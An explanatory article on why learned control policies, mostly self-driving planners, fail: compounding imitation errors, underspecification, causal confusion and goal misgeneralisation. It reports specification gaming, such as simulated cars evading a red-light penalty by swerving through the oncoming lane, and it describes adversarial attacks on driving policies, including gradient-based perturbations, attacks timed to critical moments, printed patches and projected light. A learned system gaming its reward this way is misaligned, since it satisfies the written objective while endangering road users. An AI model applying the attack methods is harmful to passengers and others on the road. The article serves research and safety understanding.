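# Brittleness and unintended strategies of learned policies in safety-critical systems

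## Learned policies, safety requirements and the two kinds of failure

A learned policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and it maps what a system observes to what the system does next. It may drive a car, steer an aircraft, dose a drug or act through software. A learned policy can fail by making errors in unfamiliar or hostile situations. It can also fail by doing exactly what its training rewarded, but in a way its designers did not want. The two failures have different causes, and a test that finds one may miss the other.

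### A car approaching a stopped vehicle

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane 80 metres ahead. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the gap, the car's speed and the grip of the tyres. The car's sensors measure only part of it. An *action* is what the car does at one moment, such as braking at 4 m/s². A *policy*, written π, assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, until the car stops or hits the vehicle.

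The *reward* is a number that the training software attaches to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's overall score is its expected return, J(π), the average of G over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an optimal policy as one that maximizes J(π).

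Real reward functions are lists of such terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the full reward function for driving policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. It loses up to 1 + 0.1v for hitting another vehicle at speed v, and up to 0.01 for discomfort for each tenth of a second of acceleration above 3 m/s². Other terms cover red lights, road edges and lane position. The rewards below are for three ways of meeting the stopped vehicle. They use the maximum for both penalties, count hard braking as discomfort, and leave out discounting and the other terms.

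| What the car does | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 2.67 m/s² at once | Stops 5 m short | 0 |
| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | Stops 10 m short | −0.5 |
| Holds its speed for 2 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | Hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s | about −2.2 |

### How training produces a policy

In imitation learning, the policy copies an expert. Software records what the expert observes and does, and training adjusts the network until its actions, given the same observations, are close to the expert's. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The main expert was the simulator's own autopilot, and the network learned to predict throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second. Imitation learning does not require anyone to write a reward, but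 the policy can learn only from what the recordings contain. The expert was braking in only 2 percent of Kieto's training samples, so the network had little data from which to learn how to respond to a stopped vehicle. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, add that the method is limited to what people can demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm changes the network to make actions followed by a high return more likely. A car that begins by driving into the stopped vehicle will learn to brake over many approaches. The Tartu policies learned through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles. One of them trained on 57 years' worth of driving in at most ten days. Developers also combine the two methods. The system in *AXE* (2026) first imitated recordings of real driving and then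 practised by reinforcement learning, with any collision ending the run immediately.

That practice takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the world responds to each action. Reinforcement learning requires far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, and much of the early experience consists of crashes. Some simulators generate camera images. Others reduce traffic to boxes and lines and run much faster. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system which used this kind of simulator, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Every simulator simplifies the world in ways that turn out to matter.

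### Closed loops and operating domains

A policy runs in a *closed loop* when its actions change the situations it encounters next. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulator that runs driving policies this way. The policy receives camera images and produces an action or a planned path, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. A model then generates the images the cameras would now record, and those images go back to the policy. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines operation as open-loop when the policy commits to a fixed path from its first observation and gets no feedback.

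Because of this loop, a close match with recorded driving is only weak evidence that a policy can drive well. At Kieto's rate, a policy makes 1,200 decisions a minute, and each one affects the observations used for the next. A policy that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the stopped vehicle, and moving faster, than the expert ever was, and the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. Kieto therefore treats low error on recorded data as necessary for driving ability but not sufficient evidence of it.

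The *operating domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, in which designers intend the system to be safe. Regulators call it the operational design domain, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* treats it together with performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. A safety record means little unless the operating domain is specified. Kieto's policy drove for hours in simulation without a collision, but it was alone on the road, so those hours are almost no evidence of how it would handle a stopped vehicle ahead.

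### Requirements on a decision and on a trajectory

A safety requirement is a condition that the system must meet everywhere in its operating domain. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, which turns commonsense driving rules into explicit requirements. A requirement can apply to a single decision, such as "do not accelerate towards an obstacle", or to a whole trajectory, such as "never collide".

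None of the three cars in the table ever accelerates, so all three satisfy the rule about decisions, but one of them crashes. At 20 m/s, with brakes that give 4 m/s², a car needs 50 metres to stop. If the gap falls below 50 metres at that speed, a collision is certain, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet and no single action has broken the rule. A driver can also break the rule without harming anyone, for example by stopping 30 metres back and then creeping forward to close up the queue.

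An inspector can check the rule about decisions by looking at one state and one action. Checking "never collide" requires a model of how the car and everything around it will move. With such a model, one can sometimes convert the requirement on trajectories into a rule about decisions. In this case, the rule is to keep the gap larger than v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is the braking deceleration it can actually achieve. This prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, provided the value used for b is right, which it may not be on a wet road.

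### Doing badly by the written objective, and doing well by the wrong one

The *intended objective* is what the designers and the people affected want the system to achieve. The *written objective* is the reward, score or rule that training or testing uses in its place. Rudner and Toner call these the ideal specification and the design specification, and add a revealed specification, which is what the system does in use. In their example, designers want a robot to move a mug without breakage, and they write a formula about keeping its distance from other objects and not taking too long.

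*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) uses a set of toy environments to measure the gap between what an agent is rewarded for and what its designers want. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and captures the designers' intent. A failure is a *robustness* problem if the two functions are identical and a *specification* problem if they differ. Much of the difficulty outside toy environments is that nobody can write down the performance function.

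A learned policy can do badly even by its written objective. For example, a car may brake too late for an overturned trailer of a kind absent from its training, which any sensible reward would count as a failure. *Brittleness* is a sharp drop in performance after a change that a competent human would handle. New UN rules also use this human standard, requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A policy can also do well by its written objective but badly by the intended one. If the reward penalises only contact with the vehicle ahead, a car can swing into the oncoming lane at full speed without losing any reward, even though no designer wanted that. Researchers call this behaviour *specification gaming*, the term in the title of Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), and also call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

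Two questions usually tell the failures apart:

1. In the situation where things went wrong, did the policy score well on its written objective? If it did not, the failure is one of robustness.
2. If it did, would the designers accept the outcome once they had seen all of it? If they would not, the policy has gamed its specification.

The Tartu policies failed in both ways. On unfamiliar maps, they sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete. They scored poorly because a stationary car reaches no waypoints, and the researchers suspect that training had included no such turns. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car drove around this line through the oncoming lane and incurred no penalty.

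For the other 84 percent or so, the first question has no single answer. Those cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, which the training reward allowed. CARLA, where the policy was evaluated, counts a violation unless the car is fully inside the junction by then. The policy did well by one written objective and badly by another, so anyone applying the test has to say which objective they mean.

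A policy can also score low because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, this happens in new situations even though the training reward was correct.

The hardest cases to classify are those in which a policy exploits an error in its simulator. Suppose a simulator overstates tyre grip, so that a car can brake at 8 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s within 25 metres. A policy rewarded for maintaining speed may learn to brake only when it is 30 metres from a stopped vehicle. This looks successful in training, but on a real road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same policy hits the vehicle at about 13 m/s. An investigator who has only the crash record will classify the failure as brittleness. Similarly, early in the Tartu project, simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds impossible for a real car until the researchers limited friction.

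Krakovna and colleagues class such behaviour as specification gaming because designers specify a task partly through their choice of training environment, so a false assumption about physics is a mistake in the specification. That seems right about the cause. In practice, it means asking the two questions separately about the training runs and the record from use, because more training in the same faulty simulator would only strengthen the behaviour.

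### Average performance and the worst case

Expected return is an average, and so are most of the figures that developers publish. A safety requirement such as "never collide" concerns the worst trajectory that can occur anywhere in the operating domain. Formal verification, a mathematical proof covering every input or trajectory in a stated set, addresses this worst case directly. An average does not, and the two can differ widely. In the stopped-vehicle example, suppose one policy brakes gently nine times in ten and, the tenth time, waits two seconds and crashes. Its average return, calculated from the table, is about −0.22. A second policy always waits one second, brakes hard and never hits anything, for an average of −0.5. The policy that crashes therefore ranks higher by return over the approach.

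A heavier penalty for collisions would reverse that ranking, but rare events still have little effect on a mean. Leike and colleagues note that the classical algorithms maximise return without regard to risk, and that the resulting policies may fail when their environment changes slightly.

Summary figures other than the mean can also miss rare failures. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* simulates 10,000 encounters with an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, three of which end in collision. The chapter lists the fifth percentile as one alternative to the mean, but the fifth percentile of 10,000 runs is roughly the 500th worst, so it does not reveal the three collisions.

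A test sample often contains no failures even when the policy sometimes fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a test of 10,000 random starts would have roughly a 90% chance of finding no falls. Whether that failure rate is tolerable depends on the consequences of a fall. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For that company, a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles is not worth deploying, however well it drives otherwise.

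An average also describes only the mix of situations it was measured in. GigaFlow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, in traffic made up of the policy's own copies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared other self-play policies' collision rates in traffic made up of their own copies and in traffic made up of cars following a different driving model. The two rates still differed after 100 billion training steps, though according to the paper, GigaFlow's method of varying the reward during training produces more robust drivers.

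## Why good training results do not fix behaviour in new situations

A policy can do well throughout training, with a correct reward and no one trying to trick it, and still fail in use. One reason is that its small errors lead it into situations the training data do not cover, where it makes more errors. The other is that many different policies fit the same training data equally well but may behave quite differently in other situations.

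### How small errors compound

Once a policy trained only by imitation is in control, it drifts away from the situations in its expert's recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the cloned policy's error rate, meaning the average fraction of steps on which it departs from the expert in situations the expert reached. The argument then runs as follows:

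1. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in situations the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore no more than the error rate at that step. Over the whole task, these chances add up to at most eT.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, a total of at most T.
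3. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of at most eT × T.

Writing C for the expected total cost, the bound is:

C(policy) ≤ C(expert) + eT²

Suppose a policy has an error rate of e = 0.0001 over the expert's situations and each run lasts T = 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of driving at twenty decisions a second. If the situations stayed familiar, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The worst-case bound is 100. A policy reaches that bound if one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and never recovers, because each of those runs contains 1,000 mistakes while the error rate over the expert's situations is still 0.0001. If the chance of going wrong were the same at every step, still with no recovery, the average would be about 48 mistakes.

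Most real mistakes can be corrected. A car that drifts ten centimetres from the centre of its lane can steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound falls to uTe if the expert could correct any mistake at an extra cost of no more than u. With u = 5, the bound is 0.5 instead of 100. But e now has to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and the expert's recordings contain little about those. In one of the paper's experiments, a policy copied an expert program playing Super Mario Bros. and often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it, and adding more recordings of the same expert did not help.

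### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and return to step 2.

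After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². This holds if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes and if some policy of the chosen kind can fit the growing collection of examples. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space. A policy that copied only the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps it learned from. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the policy trained with DAgger never fell off.

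DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and an environment where a partly trained policy can make mistakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations such a policy would reach.

Closed-loop training in a simulator removes the need to have an expert available during training. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) let a policy drive through replays of real traffic and rewarded it at each step for staying close to the recorded human driver's position and speed. They tested it among simulated cars that react to the policy, using nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving. A network trained by plain cloning scored 32.36 out of 100, and the same network trained in closed loop scored 86.51.

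Much of that difference reflects how weak plain cloning is. The best earlier imitation planner in the comparison, a larger and more elaborate network, scored 83.31 without closed-loop training. The closed-loop policy's advantage became clearer when the researchers added random noise to the steering and acceleration, which made small errors accumulate. The closed-loop policy still scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, fell to nearly 40 even though its training had included artificially disturbed recordings.

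The closed-loop policy needed 100 million simulated steps and about 4.7 times as much computing as plain cloning. Its training also omits other drivers' reactions, because the other cars in the replays follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If the policy's speed differs too much from the human's, the recording is no longer a reliable guide and the simulator ends the run.

### When errors grow more slowly, or faster

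Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how far a policy falls short of the expert after learning from a given number of demonstrations. They proved that cloning alone can keep this shortfall proportional to the number of steps, T, if training uses the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the policy uses the same network at every step, and that this network can match the expert exactly.

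Under those conditions, training can make whole runs match the expert's. If only one run in 1,000 departs from the expert at any point, the average loss is at most T/1,000, even if every such run fails completely. In the example above, that limit is 1.

A policy can match the expert exactly when it chooses among a few buttons, but can hardly do so when it sets a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with T, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. In their proof, the learner has too few recordings to tell which of two possible systems it is controlling, and the expert's corrections for one fail to stabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the expert did not do that. When they simulated a system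 of this kind, a cloned policy's errors built up so much that it did worse than random control inputs or none at all.

The result covers smooth policies that choose a single action or add the same random noise everywhere. Two techniques that are common in robotics fall outside it:

- Action chunking commits the robot to a short sequence of actions before it looks again.
- Diffusion policies produce each action by refining random noise, so the spread of possible actions can differ from one situation to another.

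Both reduced the errors in simulation. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also solve the problem. If the demonstrations lack that spread and disturbances in the system grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the errors. It is less clear how often real tasks come close to this worst case. Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and its performance relative to the expert did not worsen as the runs got longer.

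### Many policies with the same test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that developers set aside before training, and they come from the same source as the training data. If two policies act identically on everything that source produces, they will get the same score on any test drawn from it, however large, and any difference between them will appear only on inputs from elsewhere.

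D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, which were not designed to fool the classifiers, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

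The accuracy of ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Scale helped only partly. A larger image classifier, pretrained on a separate and very large image collection, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, but copies of it still varied about eight times as much on those images as on ordinary ones.

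### Learning from the wrong cue

De Haan and colleagues describe a version of this problem in driving. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so a policy can fit the recordings by learning to brake whenever the light is on. If the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the policy makes twenty decisions a second, this rule is wrong on only two of every 1,200 frames, one when braking starts and one when it ends. When the policy controls the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the policy has braked.

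A driving policy trained to imitate an expert can learn to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on, even though the light comes on because the expert brakes. This error is called causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. Covering the dashboard removes the error, even though the policy then has less information.

The car's recent movements are a similar cue, since drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against the other network's 269, with a collision figure of 6.49 against 3.38.

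To find the real cause, someone has to change the cue and see what happens, for example by switching on the brake light and asking the expert whether to brake. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could run with any combination of its inputs masked. They then used either the expert's answers or the rewards from actual runs to choose which inputs to mask.

Planners that researchers took seriously have had the same weakness. Many researchers scored their planners on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, by how closely the planned path matched the human driver's. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a network with no camera input. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based planners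 that also received the car's own motion, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed. The figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
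| Continue straight | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A planner with no view of the road matched the planners that had one on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. It did worse on a measure that Li and colleagues added, shown in the last column. They also found that 73.9% of the data consisted of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection collapsed but its plans barely changed. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, its plans became wildly unrealistic.

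Information about the car's own motion is useful, so removing it is a poor solution. Canevaro and colleagues found that adding it to a transformer trained by behaviour cloning lowered the nuPlan score from 61.25 to 54.76. Adding it to their own simpler network, which was trained in closed loop, raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. A likely explanation is that in closed-loop training the policy's actions affect what happens next, so a policy that merely repeats its last action soon does badly.

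### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent equally for pursuing the intended goal or a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

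An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because the coin often lies in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to check whether their agent was heading for it. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

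A held-out test would not have revealed this. Every level from the training source has its coin on the right, so an agent pursuing either goal would get the same score, even on a million more such levels.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case where a policy earns a low reward in a new setting and its behaviour is better explained as pursuit of some goal than as an unplanned series of actions. When they tested this definition in a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that simply got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. They regard goal-directed failures as potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

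More varied training can prevent the error. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the reward was a piece of cheese placed in a region around one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. In all these games, the researchers knew which feature to vary, whereas developers of a driving policy have no complete list of the features that happen to occur together in their data.

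### From simulation to the road, and from familiar to unfamiliar scenes

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real road raises both problems, because the physics, the sensor readings and the behaviour of other drivers all change. Small differences can compound, and training may never have determined how the policy behaves under real conditions. Both problems can occur even if the policy has not learned to exploit an error in the simulator.

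Developers often respond by randomising the simulator, which widens the range of familiar conditions, but they still have to choose that range. Suppose they vary the grip so that a car can brake at anything from 3 to 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs between 25 and 67 metres to stop. A policy that cannot sense the grip has to start braking 67 metres away every time, while one that can sense it may brake later on a good road. Neither policy has trained on ice that allows only 2 m/s², where the car needs 100 metres.

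Policies trained in simulation work better on real machines in some fields than in others. Canevaro and colleagues cite successful transfers in drone racing, four-legged walking and, in 2025, object handling by humanoid robots. They say nobody has yet fully achieved this for driving planners like theirs, which work from maps and lists of nearby objects. They ran all their own tests in simulation.

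In those tests, the researchers varied the size of their network from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The cloned versions scored between about 29 and 32 at every size. With closed-loop training, scores rose from 82.2 to 86.5 at 2.3 million parameters and then levelled off. These are small networks of one type, so the results are weak evidence about driving models with billions of parameters.

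Closed-loop training helped much less with unfamiliar scenes than with accumulated errors. The nuPlan training data contain no scenes labelled as the start of a left turn. On scenes of this type, the closed-loop policy scored 74.08 and Diffusion Planner 72.49, both well below their overall scores. On the official set of 80 scenarios in InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions, the closed-loop policy scored 37.07, while PLUTO, an imitation planner that received extra route information, scored 49.27. The policy had learned to recover from its own deviations, but it had trained on replays of ordinary traffic, which gave it little experience of rare events.

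In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning after imitation is nevertheless becoming a standard stage of training for driving models. Several recent systems still follow DAgger's pattern of applying a teacher's guidance to situations the policy itself has reached. Others reward safe and comfortable driving directly, though Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a car gives way at the right moment. They also report that scores on some benchmarks are now too close to the maximum to distinguish between good methods, and that few researchers have tested these policies on real vehicles.

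## How false or altered inputs deceive a policy

The failures described so far happen without anyone trying to cause them, but an attacker can also search for inputs that cause a policy to err and then present them to it. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model err. At first, researchers directly changed the numbers fed to the network. They later changed the scene itself, so that the policy's sensors would deliver the false data.

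### How small changes add up

A network that processes camera images receives thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula for choosing the changes, called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, θ is the network's adjustable numbers, and J is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the error grows as each number in the input increases. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so the change η moves every input number by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

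Suppose a simple driving policy has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and brakes if the total is above zero. In front of a stopped vehicle, the total is 0.6. An attacker shifts every input by 0.01, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The total becomes −0.4 and the car does not brake. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01, so a test with random noise would not reveal the problem.

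Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation, because it found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The formula works well in practice whether or not the explanation is right.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies that played four Atari games by altering their input images. Changing each pixel by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut a policy's score by half or more. An 8-bit image cannot record so small a change, so this attacker has to write directly to the policy's input. The attacker does not always need access to the policy's network, because changes computed on one policy also lowered the scores of others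 trained for the same game, though usually by less.

### Choosing the moment

Because a policy acts in a closed loop, an attacker does not have to deceive it all the time. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, 80 metres from a stopped vehicle, and needs 50 metres to stop. If an attacker hides the vehicle for slightly more than 1.5 seconds, the gap falls below 50 metres and the car can no longer stop in time, even if the policy detects the vehicle correctly afterwards. If the policy brakes only at the last possible moment, one wrong decision at that moment is enough to cause a collision.

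In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked game-playing policies only when they strongly preferred one action to another, for example when the ball in Pong was about to pass the paddle. Attacking a quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. In a second method, the attacker predicted future states and planned a series of false inputs to lead the policy to a chosen state. This method succeeded more than 70% of the time.

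Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed to alter even fewer steps. Their attacker used a learned model to predict how far each possible wrong action would take a simulated car from the centre of the road, and attacked only if the predicted damage was large. It needed to alter only one step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. Dangerous moments are also rare in ordinary driving. *Less is More* (2024) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, where most of the risk falls in the few seconds spent crossing the junction.

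### Training on altered inputs and averaging over noise

The most direct defence against small changes is *adversarial training*, in which developers keep generating adversarial examples against the current network and train it to answer them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the answers it still got wrong. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

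Adversarial training also helps policies. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), policies trained under attack performed better under later attacks, but those attacks were of the same type and size as in training. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) argues that constant attacks during training prepare policies poorly for driving, where danger is concentrated in a few moments, and proposes focusing training on those moments instead.

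*Randomised smoothing* provides a guaranteed defence against the same attack, up to a limit. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the action that most copies lead to. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 90% of noisy copies lead to "brake", no change with a total length below about 0.13 can alter the majority, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the linear policy above had a length of 1, because it shifted 10,000 inputs by 0.01 each. To guarantee the same action under a change that large, the system would need noise five times as strong and agreement among about 98% of the copies, and noise that strong hides much of the image. The guarantee also applies only to a single decision, while an attacker can alter many in a row.

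### Altered signs, patches and projected light

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually has to alter something the camera sees, because they cannot change the network's input directly. A printed pattern must then work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Researchers have often succeeded against their own models, but much less often against commercial cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the stop sign or speed limit to the driver. They tested 30 combinations of method, sign, car and the public detector used to design the attack, with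 three runs each. Of these, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, both against the stop-sign display of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other detectors.

One likely reason is memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for one second and kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it. They cleared it only after driving past its location. An attack on such a car therefore has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Suppose the approach has ten stretches and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding it in all ten is only 35%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

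The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting the false sign in each of the ten stretches, it will do so at least once 65% of the time. Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, while the car that twice missed the stop sign had a memory. The attackers designed their patterns on public detectors, which may differ considerably from those in the cars.

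Tracking has a similar effect over shorter periods. Driving software commonly keeps tracking an object for up to about three seconds after the last detection, so a detector can miss the object in some frames without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

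In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered scenes could mislead three research driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Their attacker knew each network's parameters and placed a pattern in the scene, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the pattern. Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three systems. Patterns designed to steer it out of its lane changed the networks' predictions but not the car's path. Two of the systems had a rule that used the GPS route whenever the network's planned direction strayed too far from it. The rule checks only direction, so it does not prevent an attack from stopping the car in its lane. After the researchers disabled the rule, the steering attack worked on one system, but the other's low-level controller still kept the car on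 course.

Attacks on newer research planners also affect speed and distance more than steering. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. With a single pattern added to all the recordings as if it were a physical object, the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. In a closer look at one recording, no pattern sent any planner off the road or into the wrong lane.

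Attackers can use light instead of printed images to deceive a system that relies on cameras. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a test in which a vehicle accepted projected traffic signs as real. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers put a phone screen on the back of a small model car and displayed patterns to the model car behind it. They aimed to lead the second car to a destination the attacker chose while it appeared to drive normally. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) summarises an attack on cameras that combine several exposures into one image. Rapid pulses of light make the combined image too dark, too bright or distorted.

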